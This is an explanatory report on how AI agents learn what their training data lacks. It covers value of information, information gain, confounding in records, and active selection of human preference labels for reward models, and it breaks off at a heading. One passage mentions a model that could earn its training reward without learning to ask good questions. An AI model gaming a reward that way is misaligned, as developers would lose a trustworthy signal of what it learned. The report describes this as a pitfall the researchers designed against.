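# AI agents that ask people and run experiments to learn what their training data does not contain

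## What can an AI not learn from its training data?

An AI model learns most of what it knows from data that its developers collect before training. For a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, this data is a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and often images and sound as well. The data stops at some date and contains only what somebody wrote down or recorded. So a model that has to plan a trip for a particular family, repair a company's software or look for a better battery material will soon need facts that its training could not have supplied. The three ways to get them are to ask someone, look them up, or try something and see what happens.

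### Weights and context

An LLM is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, which is set by training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in a piece of text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to make similar mistakes less likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model. They may train it on a smaller set of chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The rewards can be based on human judgements or, in areas such as mathematics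 and programming, on automatic checks.

After that, the weights normally stay the same until the developer trains the model again. If a user spends all Monday explaining something to a chatbot, its weights will be the same on Tuesday as they were before the conversation.

Monday's explanation went into the context, the material a model reads while it works, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) distinguishes "parametric memory", held in the weights, from "activation memory", the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it reads and can use for later questions without changing its weights. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) explains the trade-off between them. A model can use material in its context immediately, but that material never becomes part of the model. Writing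 it into the weights takes a slow training run for each new body of knowledge, and another whenever the knowledge changes.

A model may read a fact in its context and still not use it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which Isabelle Augenstein's group gave models passages that contradicted what they had learned in training. Some of the facts never change, some change over time, and some depend on one's point of view. A doctored passage could fairly easily change a model's answer about a permanent fact, but models tended to keep their stored answers about facts that change regularly, which are the ones most worth looking up. Augenstein adds that models keep their stored answers less often when the passages are documents from real searches rather than artificial ones.

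### How an agent works

An agent is an AI system that acts in steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. Usually it consists of a model, some tools, and software that connects them. The model reads its goal and what has happened so far, then writes out an action. Often the action is a tool call, a structured request for outside software or equipment to do something, such as search for certain words, run a program, or heat a sample to 80 degrees. The connecting software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, which the model reads before choosing its next action.

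Suppose an agent has to find out why a program crashes. It runs the program and gets an error message about a missing file. It lists the folder, sees a file with a slightly different name, corrects the name in the code and runs the program again. The agent learned all of this in context, without any change to its weights.

In this report, an experiment is an action taken to see its result, such as running the broken program. A query is a request for information from a person, a record or the world. Reading the manual would have been a query to a record.

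The cycle gives an agent results, but the agent can't always tell from them whether it did the right thing. *Echo* (2026), a paper on learning from the experience of agents already in use, points out that in open-ended work no automatic mechanism can tell whether an agent's change is the one its user wanted. For example, a program the agent has changed may run without errors but do the wrong thing.

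### Three gaps and three sources

The first kind of fact missing from a training set is what a particular person wants or knows. A model can estimate well from millions of travel reviews what people generally mean by "a quiet hotel near the station", but it cannot tell from them that a particular traveller uses a wheelchair and would rather pay more than change trains. People also know things that nobody ever wrote down, such as why a firm's database has a column that everyone ignores. Developers increasingly fill gaps in their data with synthetic data, meaning text that models or simulations produce, but it cannot replace the person as the source of these facts. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'*, "There's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's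 minds."

An AI also cannot learn from its training data what has changed since developers collected it, such as prices, laws, who holds an office, or the latest version of a software package. It can get these facts from records, including web pages, databases, files and instrument logs. Developers can update a model with further training, but they also commonly connect it to a database of recent facts, which lets them update it without repeating pre-training. Records can also supply older facts that the training data never included. A hospital's files or a company's email, for example, may go back decades and never have been public.

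The third gap is the results of experiments nobody has run. For example, there may be no record of whether a certain mixture of metals makes a stronger alloy, or whether a change to a program makes it faster. An AI agent then has to learn the answer from the experiment itself. Software that looks for scientific discoveries is much older than LLMs, but according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), it worked mainly on existing data until 1990, when Jan Żytkow and colleagues first had an AI system control laboratory equipment directly. Later systems of this kind include today's self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses each experiment based on the results of earlier ones.

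A search uses almost no resources, but a question takes up someone's time, and an experiment may use up materials or break something. Whether an answer is worth getting depends on its value of information, which is how much an agent can expect a decision to improve if it learns the answer before deciding.

By default, an agent uses what it learns for the current task and loses it when the context ends. It can keep the information by writing notes. *Forage V2* (2026) describes agents that store the lessons of past tasks as ordinary documents, which people can inspect and correct and a different model can use. Feeding the information back into training preserves it for longer, because it ends up in the model's weights. Mistakes also last longer this way, and a wrong answer can affect everyone who uses the next model instead of spoiling a single task.

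### Why acting can reveal what watching cannot

Larger records would not necessarily close the third gap. Records can contain thousands of relevant cases and still lead to the wrong conclusion because of how those cases came about.

In an invented example, two thousand patients have the same heart condition, half severely and half mildly. A drug cuts the death rate from 40% to 30% among the severe cases and from 10% to 5% among the mild ones. Doctors reasonably give it mostly to the severe cases.

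| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 240 of 800 died (30%) | 80 of 200 died (40%) |
| Mild cases | 10 of 200 died (5%) | 80 of 800 died (10%) |
| Everyone | 250 of 1,000 died (25%) | 160 of 1,000 died (16%) |

Anyone who sees only the bottom row will conclude that the drug kills people. But if a coin toss decides who gets the drug, as in a randomised trial, each group will contain about 500 severe and 500 mild cases, and 17.5% of patients will die with the drug and 25% without it.

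The two death rates differ because the drug was given to different mixes of patients. In the records, 80% of the treated patients were severe cases, so their death rate was 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. In the trial, half of the treated patients were severe cases, so their death rate was 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. Statisticians write the first quantity as P(death | drug), the probability of death among people observed to take the drug, and the second as P(death | do(drug)), the probability of death if someone steps in and gives it. Severity is a confounder because it influences both who gets the treatment and who dies.

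If the records list severity, an analyst can compare patients who were equally ill and get the right answer without a trial. But doctors also act on much that they never record, and then the correction is only partial. For example, doctors have tended to give digoxin, an old heart drug, to sicker patients. *Safety and efficacy of digoxin* (Ziff, Lane and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 52 studies of the drug. In the observational studies that gave raw counts, 26.0% of the patients on digoxin died, against 18.8% of the others. Across all the unadjusted comparisons, the risk of death was 1.76 times as high with the drug. Adjusting statistically for known differences between the patients lowered the ratio to 1.61, and matching each treated patient with a similar untreated one lowered it to 1.18. In seven randomised trials, with 8,406 patients, it was 0.99, or no difference.

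Part of that fall comes from comparing different people, since the trials enrolled only patients with heart failure and the records also covered others. But the unadjusted ratio was still 1.33 in observational studies restricted to heart failure and atrial fibrillation, a disorder of heart rhythm. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiac glycosides in patients with heart failure and reduced ejection fraction*, combined six placebo-controlled trials of digoxin and a closely related drug. They found a 21% lower rate of hospital admission for heart failure, again with no clear effect on deaths. The admissions result depends heavily on one large trial from 1997. So a drug that appeared to increase deaths in the records probably keeps some people out of hospital.

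The same problem can arise in any log an agent reads. The servers that restart most often may also fail most often, because engineers restart failing servers. An agent with the right permissions can restart a few servers at random and compare their failure rate with that of the others. If it instead picks servers that already look unhealthy, its comparison will have the same confounding as the log.

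### The "Era of Experience" argument

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that agents' own interactions must become the main source of learning in AI. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and that new theorems or technologies are by definition not in it. Agents therefore need data that improves as they do, which their own interactions provide. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using software to check them.

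Silver and Sutton also object to the way models get their rewards. When an expert rates a cake recipe by reading it, the model can never learn of a recipe that is better than the expert thinks. They would have someone bake the cake and report how it tastes. They call this a grounded reward, since it measures a consequence of the action. A person can still provide it, by reporting what happened instead of guessing beforehand. They also argue that a model trained on the expert opinion of a thousand years ago would reason about physics in theistic terms, and that further thought would not change this, because people moved past such ideas by testing them. Without such testing, they write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

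AlphaProof is a favorable example, though, because a proof checker gives reliable answers quickly and with little computation. Baking a cake takes an hour and a drug trial takes years, and Silver and Sutton say such delays could slow AI progress. They also acknowledge that earlier systems that learned by trial and error did well in games and simulations but never succeeded on messier problems. They propose a reward that combines many real-world signals and that users can correct as they go, but they only sketch the idea.

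Others reply that models can still learn a lot from existing data. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, accepts that today's models learn too little from experience, but argues that imitating people makes learning from experience possible. A model that starts from nothing would almost never solve a hard mathematics problem by luck, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. AlphaGo started from human games, while its successor AlphaZero used none. AlphaZero played better, but both were superhuman, so the human games did AlphaGo no great harm. When Patel asked Sutton in their interview whether imitation gives models a good starting point for learning from experience, Sutton said no. Sutton has since cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously, as Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports. Patel seems to be right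 that imitation is a good starting point, if only because AlphaProof also began with human proofs.

Old records can also support conclusions that nobody has drawn. King recounts how Don Swanson, in 1986, connected research on fish oil and blood viscosity with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, and hypothesized that fish oil might treat it. No publication had proposed this treatment, and someone still had to test it.

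Models can sometimes predict the result of an experiment to some degree without running it. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of research ideas whose results on standard AI benchmarks were already known, and trained small models to pick the better-performing idea in each pair from the descriptions alone. After training, they did better than much larger general-purpose models. Natural science looks harder. In *SciPredict* (2026), some leading models predicted experimental results better than human experts did, but accuracy was only about 20%, and it was no higher when the models expressed confidence. The lack of reliable confidence is the bigger obstacle to saving laboratory work, because a model that is usually wrong could still be useful if its confident predictions were accurate enough for researchers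 to skip those experiments.

An AI can learn fairly well how to experiment from existing data. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent purely by imitation, on records of an expert experimenting on small artificial systems. Each system had five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the findings to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The researchers removed from the training records every system in which D influenced E, even indirectly, then tested the agent on systems where the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent found the link by intervening on the variables itself and came close to the best possible score. Its choices fitted the optimal strategy better than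 they fitted any rule based on correlations. Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word, could also apply such strategies to new cases after reading a few worked examples with explanations.

These were toy problems, and the expert's records showed exactly the right procedure, which the scientific literature rarely does. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the agents had to intervene in a new system, because watching it was not enough.

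## When is a question or an experiment worth its cost?

An agent should seek an answer only if the expected improvement in its decision, called the value of information, is greater than the cost of getting the answer. Otherwise, it should stop and act. An answer that could not change the decision has no value. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this rule into LLM agents. They took it from Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and a 1966 paper by the engineer Ronald Howard.

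### Calculating the value of an answer

Suppose a manager tells an agent to "send the contract to Sam", and there are two Sams, a company lawyer and a client. The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the manager means the lawyer. Sending the contract to the right Sam is worth 10, and sending it to the wrong one is worth −20, because the wrong Sam should not see it. Decision theorists call these numbers utilities. Any scale works, as long as the cost of asking is measured on it too.

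The calculation has five steps:

1. Write down the beliefs: 0.7 for the lawyer and 0.3 for the client.
2. Find the best action now. Sending the contract to the lawyer has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1. For the client it is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20) = −11. So the agent would choose the lawyer, and acting now is worth 1.
3. Find the best action after each possible answer. If the manager always answers correctly, the agent will send the contract to the right Sam in either case, which is worth 10.
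4. Take the difference. The answer is worth 10 − 1 = 9.
5. Subtract the cost of asking. If interrupting the manager costs 2, the agent still gains 7 by asking.

Now suppose the manager is on a plane, but a colleague can guess which Sam it is and is right 90% of the time. The colleague will correctly say "the lawyer" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and wrongly say it with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, for a total of 0.66. After hearing this answer, the agent should be 0.63 / 0.66 = 95.5% sure that it is the lawyer.

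| Colleague's answer | Chance of hearing it | Chance that it is right | Utility of following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The lawyer" | 66% | 95.5% | 8.64 |
| "The client" | 34% | 79.4% | 3.82 |

On average, following the colleague is worth 0.66 × 8.64 + 0.34 × 3.82 = 7. Acting now is worth 1, so the colleague's answer is worth 6 before costs. If the colleague were right 70% of the time or less, the answer would be worth nothing, because the agent would do best to choose the lawyer whatever the colleague said.

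In general, let V(b) be the expected utility of the best action for an agent with beliefs b. The value of information of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(beliefs after hearing y) − V(beliefs now),

where the sum covers every possible answer y and p(y) is the probability of getting it. The agent should ask if VoI(q) is more than the cost. A perfect answer sets a ceiling, so no amount of research into which Sam the manager means can be worth more than 9.

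The value of asking depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. If the document is a lunch menu, sending it to the right Sam might be worth 1 and sending it to the wrong one 0. Acting now is then worth 0.7 and a perfect answer would add only 0.3, although the agent is as unsure as before. A rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure" would interrupt the manager in both cases.

### Expected information gain

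Sometimes nobody can say what the payoffs are. A physicist who measures a constant doesn't know every decision that the result will affect. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a measure for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". It builds on Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures uncertainty as entropy:

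H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Entropy is zero for something certain and one bit for a fair coin toss. The 70/30 question about Sam has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. A perfect answer about Sam therefore gains 0.88 bits, whether the document is a contract or a lunch menu. The colleague's answer gains 0.46 bits.

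Information gain can rank questions differently from value of information. Suppose the agent also doesn't know whether the manager would prefer a PDF or a Word file, that both are equally likely, and that either would do. An agent that wants to learn as much as possible about the manager's wishes will ask about the file format first, because the answer provides a full bit. But that answer is worth almost nothing, while the answer about Sam is worth 9. Similarly, a colleague who is right 65% of the time provides about 0.06 bits about which Sam it is, but no value, because the agent would ignore the answer.

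An agent can avoid the mistake about the file format by measuring only the uncertainty that matters to its decision. This measure still leaves out the stakes, so an agent cannot use information gain alone to decide when to stop asking. Information gain is more useful for choosing among questions that cost about the same, such as which pairs of outputs people should compare to train a model that scores outputs.

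### Can free information make a decision worse?

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why people should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Someone betting on a horse can estimate its chance of winning from the jockey alone, or from the jockey and many other facts. If a probability is just a relation between a claim and some evidence, both estimates are correct. The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a proof that free information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces its earlier versions. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

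The example of the colleague shows how the proof works. Sending the contract to the lawyer contributes 5.7 to expected utility from the cases where the colleague says "the lawyer", and −4.7 from those where the colleague says "the client". These add up to 1, the value of acting now. An agent that hears the answer first can keep the 5.7 and switch to the client in the other cases, where that choice contributes 1.3 instead of −4.7. The total is then 7. In symbols, if g(j, k) is the contribution of action j when the answer is k, then

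Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k).

An agent that chooses the best action for each answer cannot do worse than one that chooses a single action for all answers, because it could choose that same action whatever the answer. The two do equally well only if one action is best for every answer.

The proof assumes that getting the information does not itself change the outcomes. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography. A free plot summary would spoil the novel by naming the villain, so the reader is better off refusing it. One can reply that the summary is not really free, because it takes away the suspense.

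That reply is harder to make in another of the post's examples. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence about them, and put a dollar in that one. Someone then offers you a note that names the box with the dollar and is 90% likely to be right. If you don't read the note, you will take the box the psychologist expected and get the dollar. If you read it, you will follow it, and your expected payoff falls to 90 cents, even though reading it doesn't move the dollar. This analysis uses causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes.

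Few agents will meet such a psychologist. A more common problem is that real agents, unlike Good's reasoner, may not update their beliefs correctly and then pick the best action. For example, models in Augenstein's experiments often kept their stored answers after reading passages that contradicted those answers.

Good's theorem also uses the agent's own probabilities to calculate expected utility, and these may be wrong. Suppose the agent believes the colleague is right 90% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. Following the colleague's answer then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so the agent would have done better to ask nobody, even though the answer was free.

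### When looking one step ahead fails

The simplest way to use value of information is one-step lookahead. The agent values each question as if it had to act immediately after hearing the answer, asks the best one if it is worth more than it costs, and then repeats the calculation. This method can fail when two pieces of information are useful only together.

Suppose an agent may move a website's traffic to a backup server only if both servers run the same software version. Each server is equally likely to run version 1 or version 2, independently of the other. The right decision is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and checking a server costs 1. If the agent decides now, its expected utility is 5. If it checks one server first, the chance of a match is still 50% whichever version it finds, so its expected utility is still 5 before subtracting the cost of the check. An agent that looks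 only one step ahead will therefore check neither server. If it checked both, it would know whether they match and end up with 10 − 2 = 8.

Information gain doesn't solve this, because one check alone still leaves one bit of uncertainty about a match. The agent has to consider the two checks as a single plan, but the computation required grows quickly as it plans further ahead. With five possible questions at each step and two possible answers to each, it has to evaluate 10 branches to plan one step ahead and 1,000 to plan three.

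### Exploring and exploiting

Often an agent can learn how good an option is only by using it for real work, so it can't gather all its information before acting. It then has to choose between exploiting the option that looks best so far and exploring one that might turn out better.

Suppose an agent processes a company's files every night with a script that takes 30 minutes. A new script is equally likely to take 20 minutes or 50, so it would take 35 on average. If this is the last night, the agent should use the old script. But if the job will run for 100 more nights after tonight, the agent should try the new one. The trial adds an average of 5 minutes tonight, but it has a 50% chance of saving 10 minutes on each later night, for an average saving of 500 minutes. An agent that always chose the script with the lower average time would never learn whether the new script is faster.

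The calculation assumes that the agent remembers the result. If it starts every night with an empty context and no notes, the trial wastes 5 minutes.

Real trials are also noisy. A script may be slow one night because the network is busy, so the agent has to decide how many times to try it before giving up. One common method adds a bonus to each option's estimated value, with a larger bonus for options the agent has tried less. Another, Thompson sampling, picks each option with a probability equal to the agent's current belief that it is the best. Both make an agent explore a lot at first and less as evidence builds up.

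### How language models estimate these quantities

In the example of the two Sams, the probabilities were given. An LLM agent has to use its model to generate possibilities for what the user might want, estimate how likely each one is, and predict how the user would answer each question.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, did this with expected information gain. They tested their method mainly on 20 Questions, a game in which the player tries to identify something, such as an animal or a celebrity, with up to 20 yes-or-no questions. At each turn, the software does the following:

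- It has the model list a varied set of possible targets, then removes any that don't fit the earlier answers. It treats the remaining ones as equally likely.
- It has the model propose several questions.
- For each question and each possible target, it has the model estimate the probability of each answer. From these it calculates the expected information gain.
- It asks the question with the highest gain and records the answer.

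The gain from a question is the uncertainty about its answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the player already knew the target. In the paper's example, where the possible celebrities include Barack Obama and Elvis Presley, "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because knowing the celebrity would leave the answer almost as uncertain. Some earlier methods assumed that knowing the target always determines the answer, so they would have rated the two questions about equally.

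Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. On average, their method raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over telling the model to ask a good question. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, went from 45% to 93% on animals. It reached only 62% when it instead reasoned in words before each question, and 70% when it used its own judgement to choose among the same kind of candidate questions as the full method. Much of the improvement therefore came from doing the calculation explicitly.

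The method also improved film recommendations, where it could ask five questions to learn a person's tastes, but the improvement was smaller. In all these tests, another model or a second copy of the same one played the person. The benefit persisted when the two models were different, which is a little closer to working with a real user.

Dong and colleagues used value of information instead, so that an agent could also decide when to stop asking. Their software has the model assign probabilities to what the user might want and suggest a few questions, each with a fixed set of answers. For each answer, the model estimates how likely it is and how it would change those probabilities. The software then calculates the value of the best action after each answer, averages these values by likelihood, and subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question. The agent asks the question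 with the highest result if that result is above zero, and otherwise acts.

In tests, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed animals, diagnosed patients from records of real consultations, chose flights and shopped online. A correct guess of the animal was worth 1 and a correct diagnosis 10. In one animal example, where each question cost 0.05, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, although it was only 55% confident. An agent that waited for 90% confidence needed 17 questions to get the same answer. In a medical example, the agent that waited for 90% confidence stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, while the value-of-information agent asked 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation.

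That patient's case also shows the danger of looking only one step ahead. The estimated value of a question fell from 0.6 to 0.34, then rose to 2.15. If each question had cost 0.5, an agent following the same rule would have stopped at 0.34 and never reached the more valuable question.

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The comparison is demanding because they tuned the alternatives, such as the confidence threshold, separately for each task and cost, while their own method needed no tuning. The method sometimes fell slightly short. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, it scored 14.14 on the mixture of animals and diagnoses, while an agent that always used its full allowance of questions scored 14.40.

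The clear failures came when questions were expensive. These are the scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash on animals and diagnoses:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

At a cost of 0.20, the agent would have done better to ask nothing. This should not happen on average if the probabilities are accurate, because the rule allows a question only when its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Gemini probably overestimated the value of its questions.

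### What happens when the model's estimates are wrong

The example of the two Sams shows how this can happen. The agent should be about 95% sure the colleague is right if the answer is "the lawyer", and 79% sure if it is "the client". If the agent instead expects to be 99% sure either way, it will value the answer at 8.7 instead of 6. It will then ask even at a cost of 7, and lose 1 on average. Overconfidence before asking makes the agent undervalue the answer. If it is 99% sure that the manager means the lawyer, when the evidence supports only 70%, it will value a perfect answer at 0.3 instead of 9. It will then refuse to ask at a cost of 2, though asking would have brought an average net gain of 7.

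Choudhury and colleagues tested how much the model's beliefs matter by removing the step that checks possible targets against earlier answers. The model still had those answers in its context, and the software still calculated information gain, but GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%, below the 45% it achieved without any calculation. The model kept suggesting animals that earlier answers had ruled out, and it became too confident too soon. Both problems worsened as the game went on.

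It also matters which probabilities the software asks the LLM for. It can ask for the probability of an answer given the target, or of a target given the answer. In probability theory the two must lead to the same result, but with an LLM they often don't. GPT-4o did much better on animals when the calculation used its predictions of answers (93%) than when it used its inferences about targets (70%). Choudhury and colleagues attribute this to a model being able to give more sensible probabilities for a few possible answers than for a huge range of possible targets.

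Dong and colleagues' agents do rely on the model to revise its beliefs after each imagined answer. Their task was easier in one way, because the model chose from a fixed list of 100 animals or 15 diseases. The models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well on animals but less well on diseases. For each disease, the software had the model predict a yes or no based on a typical case, but real patients are often not typical.

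Dong and colleagues also supplied the payoffs and the cost of each question. A real user rarely says how annoying an interruption would be, and the tenth question in a row is probably more annoying than the first. Newer models may estimate probabilities better than the ones in these two papers, but they would still need some idea of how much each question would annoy the user.

Another approach is to train a model to ask informative questions, so the agent doesn't have to do the whole calculation each time. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded a small model according to how much each exchange with a simulated customer raised the probability it gave to the customer's true goal. They could measure this directly because they knew the true goal during training. In one test on retail and airline tasks, agents succeeded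 15.4% of the time with no clarifying questions and 17.8% with questions from the trained model. When the researchers instead rewarded questions that another model judged good, the success rate was 13.2%.

Deng and colleagues had the simulated customer give details only when a question was specific and relevant. If the customer had revealed its goal in reply to any vague question, the model could have earned the reward without learning to ask good questions.

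## Which human judgements should a model ask for during training?

Developers who train a model on human judgements have to choose which outputs people judge, because the model can produce millions and people have time for only a small fraction. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples a person will label, instead of taking them at random. Expected information gain can guide the choice, since one judgement usually takes about as much time as another.

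### How much can the choice save?

Suppose a person finds a screen too bright above some setting on a dial that runs from 0 to 1, and a program has to find that setting to within 0.001. The program tries 0.5 first. If the person says this is too bright, the setting must be lower, so the program tries 0.25 next. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to 1/1,024.

If the program tries settings at random instead, most of the labels will be for settings far from the threshold and won't help locate it. After n random labels, the gap between the nearest labelled settings on either side of the threshold averages about 2/n. Reaching the same precision therefore takes about 2,000 labels.

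Few real problems allow savings like this, partly because people's answers are noisy. If the person is right 90% of the time, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and one early mistake permanently sends the search into the wrong half. The program can repeat its questions, but a good search soon reaches the cases where people are least sure. About 10 answers will usually show which of two outputs most people prefer if 80% prefer it, but it takes about 400 if only 55% do, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the distance from 50%.

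Choosing which judgements to ask for also saves fewer of them when the model is complex. When the learner is looking for a cutoff on a line, each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities, but the quality of an essay depends on a huge number of features, and a single judgement tests only one combination of them. Choosing well also requires measuring what the learner is uncertain about, which is hard in a large neural network.

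### Reward models

Few people can say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 7.4 out of 10, but they can usually say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model turns such preference comparisons into scores. It gives each output a score r, and the usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

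If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. If A leads by two points and a person picks B, the gradient on the two scores is about seven times as large as if the person had picked A, because the predicted probability of B was only 12%.

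Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. The formula also assumes that a single scale can describe everyone's choices, so it cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores the answers that the language model writes during training, so people don't have to. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the language model without a separate reward model. It trains the language model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than a frozen earlier copy does. Both methods need many comparisons, since each comparison provides at most one bit of information.

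### Asking where reward models disagree

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games using people's comparisons of short video clips. They had each of an ensemble of reward models predict which clip in a pair a person would prefer, then asked people about the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

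Disagreement among reward models is different from uncertainty they share. If every model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first of two responses, people are probably split, and one more person's answer will teach the models little. If half of the models predict 10% and the other half 90%, the answer will show which half is closer to the truth.

Christiano and colleagues got mixed results from choosing pairs by disagreement, a method they described as a crude approximation. When they repeated their experiments with random pairs, they found that choosing by disagreement had made performance worse on some tasks.

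The benefit of choosing which questions to ask depends on how the learner represents its uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five methods on 12 simulated control tasks in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Each method started with 8 labelled comparisons and asked for 60 more from a pool of 150,000. They scored how quickly each reward model's predictions improved. Choosing the questions instead of picking them at random raised the score of an ensemble by 0.12 and the scores of two other methods by 0.03 and 0.04. It didn't help dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of a single network.

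Zhou and Biyik's own method keeps a running estimate of uncertainty over a small set of directions in which the network's weights can change. Choosing questions instead of asking random ones improved its results by only 0.01, which could be chance. Even with random questions, it learned faster than the ensemble did with chosen ones, so improving the learner helped more here than improving the questions.

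### Varied comparisons and close calls

Statisticians have a long-established way to plan a whole set of questions, based on a quantity called Fisher information. It measures how precisely a set of observations would determine a model's unknown numbers. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied it to the last layer of a reward model, which multiplies a list of features by weights and adds them up to get the score. For a set of comparisons, the Fisher information is

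I = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ,

where p is the predicted probability that the first answer wins and d is the list of differences between the two answers' features.

The factor p(1 − p) gives the most weight to pairs where p is close to 50%. It is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 at 90%, and about 0.01 at 99%. Shen and colleagues compare a pair with a predictable winner to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

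The other factor, d dᵀ, favours variety. Suppose the only features are length and politeness. Comparisons between long and short answers that are equally polite provide no information about the value of politeness, even if the choices are close. The method looks for the set of comparisons that maximises the determinant of I. The determinant is zero if the set leaves any combination of features untested, so the method won't use all its labels on length.

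Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The two methods based on Fisher information produced the most accurate reward models and the steadiest results. They worked better when the researchers retrained the reward model after every 125 labels than after every 1,000. Comparing answers to different prompts also helped in most cases. All the labels came from existing reward models rather than people.

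Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, criticize standard designs for requesting labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. If the difference between two items' scores could be anywhere from 1 to 5, its size is very uncertain, but the same item wins throughout that range. A range from −0.5 to 1 is narrower but includes zero, so either item could win. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm asks about the pair whose range would have to shrink the most to settle the winner.

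The paper illustrates the saving with d unrelated pairs, all with clear winners except one, whose scores differ by only ε. A method that reduces uncertainty evenly needs about d/ε² labels to get every winner right, while the paper's method needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a difference of 0.1, that is about 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

Half of those 200 labels go to the near-tie, which may not be the best use of them. If two answers are almost equally good, picking the wrong one does almost no harm, so the label has little value. People's judgements are also least reliable when the answers are close. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) therefore looks for comparisons that are informative but that people can still make with confidence. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*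 (Li and Yan, 2025) focuses comparisons on the score differences that matter most for improving the trained model. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

A learner can also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes methods that select a comparison and the person who will judge it together, since people differ in expertise and reliability. Such a method could send a question about drug doses to a pharmacist.

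### Treating the choice as a bandit problem

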